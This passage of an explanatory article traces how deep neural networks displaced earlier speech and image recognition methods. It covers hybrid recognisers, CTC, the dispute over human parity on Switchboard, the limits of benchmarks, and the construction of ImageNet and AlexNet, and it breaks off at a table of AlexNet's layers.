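# Deep learning in speech and image recognition, and what it led other sciences to expect

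## Speech and image recognition before deep learning

Speech recognition turns a recording of speech into written words. Image classification chooses, from a fixed list, the label that describes a picture. For decades engineers approached both in much the same way. Experts decided which properties of the sound or picture to measure, and a statistical model learned from examples how those measurements related to words or labels. Deep learning instead trains neural networks with several layers, which learn their own intermediate descriptions of the data. Between 2009 and 2012 it overtook the older systems, first in speech and then in images. Researchers in chemistry, biology, medicine and physics soon tried it on their own problems.

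### The speech recogniser of 2008

Gales and Young (2008), in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, describe a design that almost every large-vocabulary recogniser of the time shared. The recogniser first computes features, which are measurable properties of the raw data. Every 10 milliseconds it takes a slice of sound about 25 milliseconds long, called a frame, and measures the energy in around 20 frequency bands, spaced roughly as the human ear spaces them. It then takes the logarithms of these energies and applies a cosine transform, which smooths the result and leaves the numbers nearly uncorrelated. Adding the rates of change from frame to frame brings the total to about 40 numbers per frame. Engineers designed these steps by hand, without using training data, partly from knowledge of hearing and partly to suit the next stage, which worked best on uncorrelated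 numbers.

The next stage, the acoustic model, scores each frame against the sounds of the language. English has about 40 basic sounds, or phones; "bat" has three. But a phone changes with its neighbours (the "p" in "stop that" loses its burst of air), so engineers modelled each phone separately for every pair of neighbours. Forty phones give 64,000 combinations of a phone and its two neighbours, usually with three successive states each, and no collection of recordings covers them all. A clustering procedure therefore merged similar states until between 1,000 and 10,000 remained. Each remaining state had a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves in 40 dimensions, which gave the probability density of a frame's numbers if the speaker was in that state.

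A hidden Markov model arranges the states in an ordered chain. At every 10-millisecond step, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, with probabilities learned from recordings, so it can match the same word spoken quickly or slowly. The model assumes that each frame depends only on the current state and not on earlier frames, which is false of real speech. Researchers included rates of change among the features partly to compensate for this.

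Finally a language model estimates how likely each word is, given the one or two (or three) words before it, from counts in large bodies of text. Write Y for the frames and w for a candidate sequence of words. The recogniser needs the w with the highest probability given Y, and by Bayes' rule

P(w | Y) = p(Y | w) × P(w) / p(Y).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and search for the w that maximises the product of p(Y | w), from the acoustic model, and P(w), from the language model. In practice the acoustic model outweighed the language model, so engineers multiplied the logarithm of P(w) by a constant they found by trial, typically between 8 and 20.

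The 2008 recogniser already learned most of its parameters from data, but experts supplied the features, the list of phones and the pronunciation dictionary. According to Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, the weak point was the Gaussian mixture. A speaker produces sound by varying a fairly small number of things, so a window of several hundred measurements varies in only a few ways, and Gaussians describe such data inefficiently. The paper gives the example of points near the surface of a sphere, which the right kind of model captures with a handful of parameters, while a Gaussian mixture needs a very large number of simple components. The first deep speech results came from replacing the Gaussian mixture and keeping the rest of the pipeline.

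### The image classifier of 2010

A good image classifier of 2010 had a similar structure. It began with local descriptors, most often the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which David Lowe had introduced in 1999. SIFT describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. It divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid and records the strength of the changes in eight directions for each cell, which gives 128 numbers. Lowe designed SIFT so that these numbers would change little when an object appeared larger, rotated or differently lit.

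One photograph yields hundreds or thousands of descriptors, but a classifier needs one fixed-length list of numbers. Systems usually matched each descriptor to the nearest of several thousand typical patches and counted the matches, often separately for different regions of the picture to keep some of its layout. A linear classifier then multiplied each count by a weight, added up the products for each label and chose the label with the highest total. Only the typical patches and the weights were learned from data.

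The arrangement was already in use in the 1960s, when a team at the Stanford Research Institute built a system to read handwritten letters and digits. It used 84 edge detectors, pooled over regions of the image, and a piecewise linear classifier (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). The system misread 31.7% of the characters, while people misread 15.7%. By 2010 engineers had much better descriptors and far more images.

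### Word error rate and top-5 error

Researchers score a speech recogniser by its word error rate (WER). They compare its output with a correct transcript, count the words it substituted, deleted and inserted, and divide the total by the number of words spoken. If someone says the ten words "please send the red folder to the office on Monday" and the recogniser outputs "please send the bread folder to office on a Monday", it has substituted "bread" for "red", deleted a "the" and inserted an "a". Those three errors give a WER of 30%. A missing "the" counts as much as a wrong name, and the rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser can insert any number of words.

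A word error rate (WER) means little without the name of the test. The handbook chapter *Speech Recognition* (2013) gives 5 to 10% as typical for dictated newspaper text. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, error rates had stalled at 20 to 30% around 2000, as the linguist Mark Liberman recalls in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015). Rates still vary widely between tests with newer methods. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives rough figures for 2023–24 of 1.4% on clean audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded from across the room. In *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009), Baker, Deng and colleagues warned that accuracy fell significantly when the audio differed from the training conditions, in many cases even slightly. Such a difference is now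 called distribution shift.

Errors are simpler to count for images, since each picture in the test has one correct label. The best-known contest, run on a collection called ImageNet, popularized a lenient measure called top-5 error, which is the share of images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. If the correct label is missing from the five guesses on 25 of 100 pictures, the top-5 error is 25%. Guessing at random among the contest's 1,000 labels would give 99.5%. The leniency is reasonable because a photograph may show several things while its label names only one, and because some labels are hard to tell apart. Hardt and Recht count 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 labels.

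### Neural networks, and why they were out of favour

A neural network consists of layers of units that each do a simple calculation. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total x through a nonlinear function such as 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives a value between 0 and 1. Without the nonlinear function, each output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many layers the network had. The last layer turns its totals into a probability for each possible answer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

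Training begins with small random weights. The network processes an example whose answer is known, and a cost function measures how far its probabilities are from the correct ones. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule to calculate how much the cost would change if each weight changed slightly. With the usual cost function, the error signal for each possible answer is the probability it received minus the probability it should have received, so a correct answer that got 0.2 has a signal of −0.8, and a wrong one that got 0.7 has a signal of +0.7. To get the signal for a unit in a lower layer, the algorithm multiplies the signal of each unit above it by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of the lower unit's activation function. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and the process repeats over the whole training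 set many times.

The same arithmetic made depth a problem. The slope of the curve above is never more than 0.25, so five layers multiply a signal by at most 0.25 to the fifth power, about a thousandth, unless large weights make up for the loss. Hinton and colleagues wrote that the signals had very different sizes in different layers unless researchers chose the starting weights with care. Networks with many layers also had enough free parameters to fit accidental features of the training examples, which is called overfitting.

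A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small filters at every position of an image or signal. A filter is a small set of weights. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products, and the sum is large where the signal resembles the filter. For example, when the filter (−1, 0, 1) slides along the values 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, it gives 0 where the three values beneath it are equal and 5 where it straddles the step, so it detects a rise at any position. For a picture, the filter is a small square that moves across and down. A 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights however large the picture is, whereas a single unit connected to every pixel of a 28 by 28 image needs 784. SIFT also detects changes in brightness at many positions, but an expert fixed its calculation, whereas backpropagation sets the weights of a convolutional filter.

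Neural networks were already decades old in 2009. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron, a machine that learned to sort 20 by 20 pixel images into two classes. Around 1990 speech researchers had some success with networks of one hidden layer, but the advantage over Gaussian mixtures was too small to displace them. Hinton and colleagues say that the computers and training methods of the day were inadequate for networks with many layers and large amounts of data. Speech researchers continued to use networks mostly to provide extra features for the older systems. Networks also worked in image recognition, but many researchers preferred support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin. The difference in accuracy was small. On the February 1999 leaderboard for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best convolutional system had an error of 0.7%, against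 0.8% for the best support vector machine. Training a support vector machine also has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, while training a neural network offers no such guarantee.

### How speech research came to rely on shared tests

Those 0.7% and 0.8% figures are comparable only because everyone used the same digits. In speech research, the habit of using shared data grew out of a funding crisis, and Liberman gives the fullest account of it. In 1966 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, chaired a committee whose unenthusiastic report on machine translation ended American funding for that subject for more than 20 years. In 1969 he wrote that the typical speech recognition project "has been an experience, not an experiment". The US defence research agency DARPA funded a speech understanding programme from 1972 to 1975, judged it a failure and stopped. Liberman finds no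 American research funding for speech recognition from then until 1986, though company laboratories such as IBM's continued their work.

Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed the programme that restarted DARPA's speech research. His plan answered Pierce's complaint that the field relied on glamour and deceit. Before work began, the organisers published a detailed definition of the task, the scoring software and a body of training data. They held back the test data for periodic evaluations run by a neutral agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after which competitors had to explain their methods to one another. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. Yet people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and groups with no DARPA money joined in. According to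 Liberman, none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on language processing used a published dataset or a formal metric, while all 274 at a comparable conference in 2010 used published data and published evaluation methods.

Credit for the idea is slightly uncertain. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) names Fred Jelinek of IBM alongside Wayne and attributes the term "Common Task Framework" to Jelinek. Liberman founded the consortium that distributes much of the speech data and later wrote a history of the programmes with Wayne, so he is not a detached witness. But documents from the time support the main point. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) already described the work as emphasising "objective performance evaluation". Baker and colleagues agree that shared recordings and NIST's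 tests were critical, but they also give a good share of the credit to cheaper computing and larger datasets. How much progress the tests caused on their own is a matter of judgement, because the tests, cheaper computing and larger datasets arrived together.

Researchers have a mathematical reason to keep a test set hidden, because when they choose a model by its score on some data, the winning score is partly luck. Hardt and Recht give worst-case errors for k models scored on n test examples. If the models are fixed in advance, scores can differ from true performance by roughly √(log k / n). If each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones, the difference can be roughly √(k / n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, leaving out constants, these errors are about 3 and 32 percentage points. Data leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training,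 makes test scores unreliable more directly.

TIMIT, an early product of the DARPA programme, is one such benchmark. It contains recordings of 630 Americans speaking ten sentences each, about five hours in all, divided into training and test sets. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments and 92% were white, so a score on TIMIT measures performance on people like them.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of the modern benchmark: a prediction problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public ranking. Computer vision adopted benchmarking in stages. Raji and colleagues identify FERET, a 1993 face recognition programme, as one of the first to introduce it. ImageNet began as a large database of labelled photographs. In 2010 it became a yearly contest with 1,000 categories, and it made benchmarking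 standard for image classification. Critics, including Raji and colleagues, think people read too much into its scores.

### Transfer of weights and transfer of method

When scientists in other fields say that they "used deep learning from image recognition", they may mean transfer of weights, which is the reuse of a trained network's learned parameters on a new task. For example, a radiologist might take a network pretrained to label ImageNet photographs, replace its final layer with one for the new labels, and fine-tune the network by continuing the training on a smaller set of X-rays. Hardt and Recht say that real-world applications that use the ImageNet contest data often use them in this way.

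Transfer of method means reusing an architecture or training procedure but training from scratch. Convolution, for example, is used in both image and speech recognition. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the filter moves horizontally and vertically over an image but only along time for speech. The operation is the same, but the speech network need not contain any weights learned from images.

Transferring weights and transferring the method rest on different assumptions. Transferring weights helps if descriptions learned from photographs of dogs and furniture are still useful on the new images, and it is most attractive when labelled examples are scarce. Transferring the method requires enough labelled data to train on and a problem whose structure suits the design, as when a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, but the new data need not resemble photographs. A network pretrained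 on photographs can therefore do poorly on X-rays while the same design, trained from scratch on a hundred thousand X-rays, does well. With only a few hundred X-rays, the pretrained network may do better.

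## Benchmark results in speech recognition

Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto visited Microsoft Research in 2009, and the two groups began working together. That December they held a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition at Whistler, Canada. Deng (2014), in *Industrial Impact of Deep Learning*, quotes two invitees who doubted the idea. One thought the workshop was not worth the flight. The other called the idea crazy, because a speech waveform is "not like pixels for image recognition" and working from it is "more like using photons". By 2012 groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had all found that deep networks made fewer errors than the Gaussian mixtures they replaced.

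### How the hybrid recogniser works

Engineers call the new systems hybrids because a neural network scores each frame of sound while the rest of the 2008 recogniser is unchanged.

To prepare the training data, an older, already trained Gaussian recogniser aligns each recording with its transcript and labels each frame with the tied state (one of thousands of merged phone states) that the speaker was probably in. The network then learns to predict that label from the frame and its neighbours. Google's network took 11 consecutive frames of 40 numbers each, passed them through four hidden layers of 2,560 units, and gave a probability for each of 7,969 states.

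The hidden Markov model cannot use these probabilities directly. It needs p(x | s), the probability density of the sound x if the speaker is in state s, whereas the network supplies P(s | x), the probability of the state given the sound. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x | s) = P(s | x) × p(x) / P(s).

P(s) is the prior frequency of state s, the share of training frames labelled s. The recogniser drops p(x), which is the same for every state at a given moment, and uses P(s | x) / P(s) as the score.

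If 30% of the training frames are silence and 0.1% belong to the burst of a "t", the network might give some frame a probability of 0.45 for silence and 0.05 for the burst. Silence looks nine times as likely, but dividing each probability by the label's frequency in the training data gives silence a score of 1.5 and the burst a score of 50. The burst is so rare that even 0.05 is strong evidence for it. Hinton and colleagues report that this division made little difference on some tasks but can matter when a few labels, such as silence, dominate the training data. Google's engineers had to soften these frequencies before their system worked well.

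The early groups did not yet trust backpropagation to train so many layers from random weights, so they first used generative pretraining. (This differs from pretraining on another dataset, because it uses the same recordings with the labels left out.) Each layer in turn learns to reconstruct its own input. The algorithm switches hidden units on or off according to the input v, rebuilds an approximate input from those hidden units h, and changes each weight by

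Δw = ε (⟨v h⟩ for the data − ⟨v h⟩ for the reconstruction),

where ε is a small step size and the angle brackets denote averages. A weight grows if its two units are active together more often with real data than with the reconstruction. The hidden units of one layer then serve as data for the next. Finally the engineers add the output layer and train the whole network on the labels. Generative pretraining soon proved less important than it had seemed. On Switchboard it lowered the word error rate by less than one percentage point, and Hinton and colleagues concluded that well-chosen random starting weights could shorten training just as much, with less effort.

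### TIMIT, then Switchboard

At Whistler, the Toronto group presented results on TIMIT, the five hours of read sentences described above. TIMIT is scored by phone error rate, which is like word error rate but counts phones. On the 192 sentences of the core test, an ordinary hidden Markov model system had an error of 27.3%, and a network with six hidden layers had 22.4%. The best Gaussian system, which used more elaborate training, still did better, at 21.7%. The researchers then removed the cosine transform, which had been included to suit the Gaussian models, and an eight-layer network that took the frequency-band energies directly reached 20.7%.

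Microsoft researchers compared a neural network with a model of vocal tract movement that they had spent years on. The error rates were close, 23.4% for the network and 24.8% for the older model, but Deng found that the two made very different mistakes. The network did worse on short vowels, which he blamed on its 11-frame window including too much of the neighbouring sounds.

Good results on TIMIT had often failed to carry over to large vocabularies, so the later tests on large vocabularies were more important. The table gives the results that Hinton and colleagues collected from Microsoft, IBM and Google. The last column is the share of the Gaussian system's errors that the network removed.

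| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (sentence errors) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Switchboard, 2003 test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |

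Switchboard drew the most attention because it was public and other groups could compare results. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013) reports a word error rate of 17.0% for the network on the 2000 test, against 23.6% for the Gaussian system trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The 16.1% in the table includes two refinements, realigning the training data and removing the smallest weights.

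The 23.6% baseline was a fair comparison for the network, since both were trained on the same speech and made a single pass over the test without adapting to the speaker. But a Gaussian mixture system trained on 2,000 hours of speech, with speaker adaptation and several passes, reached 17.1% on the same test. So the first deep network roughly equalled the best older system with less than a sixth of the training data and a much simpler procedure.

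In a set of slides, Deng concludes "the more data, the better!" from gains of about 10%, 20% and 30% on TIMIT, voice search and Switchboard. The error rates on the same slide give gains of 6%, 17% and 33%, which still fit that conclusion. The wider table fits it less well, since Google's YouTube network had 1,400 hours of data and removed only 9% of the errors. But the tasks and baselines differ too much for the table to settle the question.

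These four discoveries were connected, since Microsoft and Toronto worked together and the networks that did well on TIMIT were the starting point for the larger tasks. Their agreement is still persuasive because Microsoft, IBM and Google each compared the network with a Gaussian system that their engineers had tuned heavily. They tested different kinds of speech, and the network performed better each time.

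The hybrid also suited companies that already had a recogniser. Earlier networks had predicted 100 to 200 phone states, and Microsoft's move to thousands of tied states greatly improved accuracy. According to Deng, the company first made the change to preserve its investment in its existing search software. Speed was a concern because a network uses nearly all its weights on every frame. One system needed 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech, but storing the weights as 8-bit numbers and using special processor instructions cut that to 0.21 seconds, and a graphics processor cut it to 0.066. By 2014 the large speech companies had adopted deep networks, and George Dahl of the Toronto group had already used them in a drug-activity contest run by Merck.

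### The longer record

Gaussian systems cut the word error rate on telephone conversations from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000. Progress then slowed but resumed with deep networks, and IBM's systems reached 8.0% in 2015 and 6.6% in 2016.

Better networks were only part of the reason for the improvement on Switchboard. The later systems learned from about 2,000 hours of speech, compared with 309 for the first Switchboard network, and they combined several networks of different designs. Many used recurrent networks, which carry information from one frame to the next instead of depending on a fixed window. Better language models helped too. The benchmark results measure the field's overall progress, but not how much each change contributed.

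### Learning without aligned transcripts

The hybrid depended on an older recogniser to label its frames. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, removes that dependence. The network needs only a recording and its transcript, without the timing of each word.

For every frame, the network gives a probability to each letter and to one extra symbol, the blank, which stands for "no new letter". A path is a sequence with one symbol per frame. To turn a path into text, the algorithm first merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. If "–" is the blank, the path s s – e e – e becomes s – e – e, and then "see". The path s s – e e e gives only "se", because a double letter always needs a blank in the middle.

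Many paths lead to the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities:

P(text | sound) = the sum, over all paths that collapse to the text, of p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

where p_t is the probability of the path's symbol at frame t, and T is the number of frames. Take the word "no" and three frames. Suppose the network's probabilities are as follows.

| | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
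| Frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five paths collapse to "no": n n o (0.147), n o o (0.147), – n o (0.042), n – o (0.196) and n o – (0.042), which sum to 0.574. Training adjusts the weights to raise this total for the correct transcript, so the training data don't need to specify which path is right. Real recordings have far too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the sum frame by frame, reusing the partial totals.

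Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) multiplies the probabilities of the symbols at each frame, which treats them as independent once the sound is known. A CTC network therefore cannot directly use the letters it has already produced when choosing the next one, so engineers often add a separate language model. Biologists later used CTC to read DNA sequences from electrical signals, where the alignment between signal and sequence is also unknown.

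### Human parity

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported that Microsoft's recogniser had caught up with professional transcribers. The usual figure for human error on telephone conversations was 4%, but they traced it to a "personal communication" and could find no data behind it, so they measured the error rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week the researchers included the 2000 test set without telling the firm. One transcriber typed each passage from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it.

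Human transcribers had a word error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of casual calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system scored 5.8% and 11.0%. The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so the system's 0.1-point lead there amounts to about 21 words. Microsoft's researchers later said the difference between the two Switchboard results was not statistically significant.

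In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM disputed Microsoft's claim of human parity. Three transcribers worked on the test independently, and a fourth, senior one checked each transcript. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings. The best transcriber's error rate was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's newest recogniser scored 5.5% and 10.3%, better than Microsoft's on both, but the researchers concluded that it had not reached human performance on Switchboard and called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

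| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

In reply, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) attributed IBM's lower human error rate to more listening passes, a pool of transcribers and access to the surrounding conversation. Microsoft's transcribers had heard only the short segments given to its system. Both measurements are reasonable, but Microsoft compared its system with ordinary commercial transcription of the same input, while IBM compared its own with the best that careful people could do.

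On Switchboard the result depends on the choice of human standard, and even IBM's recogniser did slightly better than the weakest of its three checked transcribers. On CallHome the machine trailed all three by at least 2.5 points, or more than 500 words. The claim of parity therefore holds for conversations between strangers if the standard is routine transcription, but fails for conversations between friends if the standard is careful transcription.

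Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the machines' training data, some of them in as many as eight conversations. The test sentences were new, but acoustic models are good at memorising voices, so the overlap resembles mild data leakage. The CallHome test also differed in style from the training speech, almost all of which came from strangers talking on assigned topics.

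Part of IBM's improvement came from image recognition. The company replaced an older convolutional design with a residual network, or ResNet, a design that had performed well on ImageNet. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its input to its output through a shortcut connection, which makes very deep networks easier to train. IBM treated a stretch of speech as a picture with frequency on one axis and time on the other. ResNets for images pad the edges so that a block's input and output have the same size and can be added. Padding along the time axis would have kept the network from processing a whole utterance efficiently, so the engineers left it out and cropped the shortcut to match.

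The ResNet's design came from image recognition, and training the network on speech took about 80 days. Alone, it had an error rate of 7.6% on Switchboard, slightly worse than the best recurrent network's 7.2%. Combining the two lowered the error rate to 6.8%, because they made different mistakes. Better language models then lowered the combined system's error rate from 6.7% to 5.5%, a larger improvement than the ResNet had provided.

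### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons use many tests at once. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that by 27 March 2026 covered 86 systems and 12 datasets, including audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls and parliamentary speeches. On English clips of up to 30 seconds, the best system had an average error of 5.42% and the tenth-best 6.05%. On longer recordings, the best average was 7.32%. These averages are not comparable with the Switchboard figures, partly because the leaderboard's scoring removes filler words such as "um".

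Some of the ranked systems still use CTC, but the most accurate ones produce their text with a transformer, a network that takes account of the words already written. The best CTC system ranked only 34th, with an error of 7.40%, but it transcribed 2,730 seconds of audio per second of computing, compared with 525 for the top-ranked system.

Averages over well-known tests hide large differences between speakers. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded 129 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 English accents and ran 12 openly available models on them. The average error was 6.2% for Australian speakers and 7.1% for General American, but 14.1% for Scottish and 14.8% for Singaporean speakers. The best model averaged 8.3%, but its error still more than doubled from General American (5.0%) to Scottish (11.1%). The company behind the test sells speech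 technology, but it commissioned new recordings, which cannot have been in the models' training data. Most accents have only 10 to 13 speakers, so the differences between accents partly reflect differences between individual speakers.

Most recognisers need long recordings cut into pieces, and results on the same test depended heavily on how this was done. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 had an error of 10.7% when people marked the boundaries and 42.9% when a program cut the calls every 30 seconds.

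Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, tested 40 systems on private recordings. The ten best had error rates of 2.6 to 4.0% on speech over music, but 12.5 to 19.5% on speech over noise such as chatter and traffic. They attribute the gap to chatter itself containing speech, which a system cannot simply filter out. The same ten systems had error rates of 4.4 to 7.0% on native speakers and 6.6 to 13.0% on speakers from countries such as India and Nigeria, where English is widely used as a second language. These numbers are less reliable than the call-centre ones, because the music and noise clips add up to about 40 minutes and the reviewers corrected transcripts that a model had drafted, which may favour systems that make similar mistakes. The team, which works for the voice AI company Hume AI, also found signs that many leading models had been tuned to public benchmarks.

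The widest gaps appear in specialised speech. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025) tested Parakeet, one of Nvidia's leading models, on English from African speakers. Its error rate was 1.69% on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, but 30.20% on passages read in more than 100 African accents, many of them medical, and 41.88% on recordings full of African names. Accent does not explain the whole gap, because the model scored 11.23% on unscripted conversations between African speakers, about the same as its 11.16% on a standard test of business meetings. Unfamiliar names and clinical terms probably account for much of the rest. The researchers work for Intron Health, which makes the model with the best overall results on the African tests (11.83% on the read passages). They did not report that model's scores on the standard tests, so their results don't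 show whether it gave up accuracy elsewhere.

Even the first deep recognisers made many more errors on recordings unlike their training data. Yu and colleagues trained a network on voice searches recorded at 16 kHz. Its error rate was 27.5% on similar recordings and 53.5% on the same test recordings reduced to 8 kHz, roughly telephone quality. When they also converted part of the training speech to 8 kHz, the error rates were 28.3% at 16 kHz and 29.3% at 8 kHz.

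### Reading a benchmark record

Small differences in word error rate can come from the scoring. Some of IBM's reference transcripts had "T. V." where others had "T V". When the researchers removed the full stops, the error rate on one 2004 test fell from 8.0% to 7.1% with the same recogniser. In the call-centre study, cleaning up spelling and formatting lowered error rates by about one percentage point. That is about ten times the lead on which Microsoft based its claim of human parity, and more than the gap between first and tenth place on the 2026 leaderboard.

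A subtler problem is that some of the progress might have been adaptation to a single test. By 2017 researchers had been reporting results on the same 40 Switchboard speakers for 17 years, so Saon and colleagues added four test sets that had not been used for more than a decade. Between their starting network and their final system, errors fell by 31% on Switchboard and by 26 to 32% on the other five sets, which suggests that the improvement was not specific to Switchboard. However, the final system's error rate was 5.5% on Switchboard and averaged about 8% over all six sets.

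A benchmark record is good evidence that one method beats another, especially when both had the same training data, as in the comparison of Gaussian mixtures and neural networks trained on 309 hours of speech. It is much weaker evidence of how many errors a system will make on other speech. To find its own error rate, a hospital or call centre has to transcribe some of its recordings by hand and compare them with the system's output.

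## Benchmark results in image recognition

Image researchers already had common tests before ImageNet, but the tests were small. In 2010 the main yearly contest, PASCAL VOC, covered 20 kinds of object in 19,737 photographs. The ImageNet contest, which began that year, covered 1,000 kinds in nearly 1.5 million photographs. In 2012 a convolutional network won it by about ten percentage points.

### Building ImageNet

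Fei-Fei Li began the project after she moved to Princeton in January 2007. She had earlier put together Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied training data. She also knew an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on her memoir, a mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far". Most of her colleagues were refining models and training them on very little data. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, describe their aim as shifting the field's focus from modelling to data. (This is her student Jia Deng, not the Li Deng who worked on speech at Microsoft.)

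The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "husky" falls under "working dog", which falls under "dog". In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to find 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun entries. They typed each entry's synonyms into several image search engines, then searched again with a word added from the parent category ("whippet dog") and with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about one search result in ten was correct.

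People had to remove the other nine. Li first planned to hire students, but that failed because the work would have taken too long. She and Deng calculated in their slides that checking 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 categories three times, at 2 images per second, would take one person 600 million seconds, or about 19 years of non-stop work. The team turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where some 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled the images between 2007 and 2010.

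Each worker read a definition and marked the pictures that contained the object. Because workers made mistakes and disagreed, several voted on each picture, and the number of votes varied by category. The team had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category and calculated how likely each pattern of votes was to be right. With two yes votes and none against, a picture was 97% likely to be correct for the category "cat" but only 83% likely for "Burmese cat". When an independent group checked 80 categories, 99.7% of the images were correctly labeled. The method confirmed that a label fit a picture but not that it was the only label that fit, so the contest allowed five guesses per picture.

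ImageNet drew little notice when it appeared in 2009, and Li started the contest partly to draw attention to it. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe the contest in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The organisers chose 1,000 categories, none of which contained another. From 2012 the training set had 1,281,167 images, with 732 to 1,300 per category. Another 50,000 images were for tuning and 100,000 for testing. Contestants received the test images without labels and sent their predictions to a server, which protected the test data much as DARPA's speech evaluations had.

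### The winners of 2010 and 2011

A team from NEC, the University of Illinois and Rutgers won the first contest with a top-5 error of 28.2%. The team used SIFT and a second hand-designed descriptor, and averaged the predictions of six models. Xerox's European research centre came second with 33.6%, then won in 2011 with 25.8%. Xerox used Fisher vectors, a refinement of the patch counts that most image classifiers of 2010 relied on. A Fisher vector records how many descriptors resemble each typical patch, and also how they differ from it on average and how widely they spread. A linear support vector machine for each label then classified the images.

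Eleven teams entered the ImageNet challenge in 2010, and four entered in 2011. Fei-Fei Li later wrote that if ImageNet was a bet, it was time to start wondering "if we'd lost".

### Inside AlexNet

Six teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2012, and five of them used hand-designed features. The sixth was Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who called their entry SuperVision. Their network, now known as AlexNet, took in the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The only preparation was to resize the image and subtract the training set's average from each pixel. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes the network.

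AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit has a weight for every value from the layer below.

| Layer | Size | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 0.03 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 0.3 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 0.9 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 0.7 |
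| Convolution 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 0.4 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units, 9,216 inputs each | 37.7 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units, 4,096 inputs each | 16.8 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 units, 4,096 inputs each | 4.1 |

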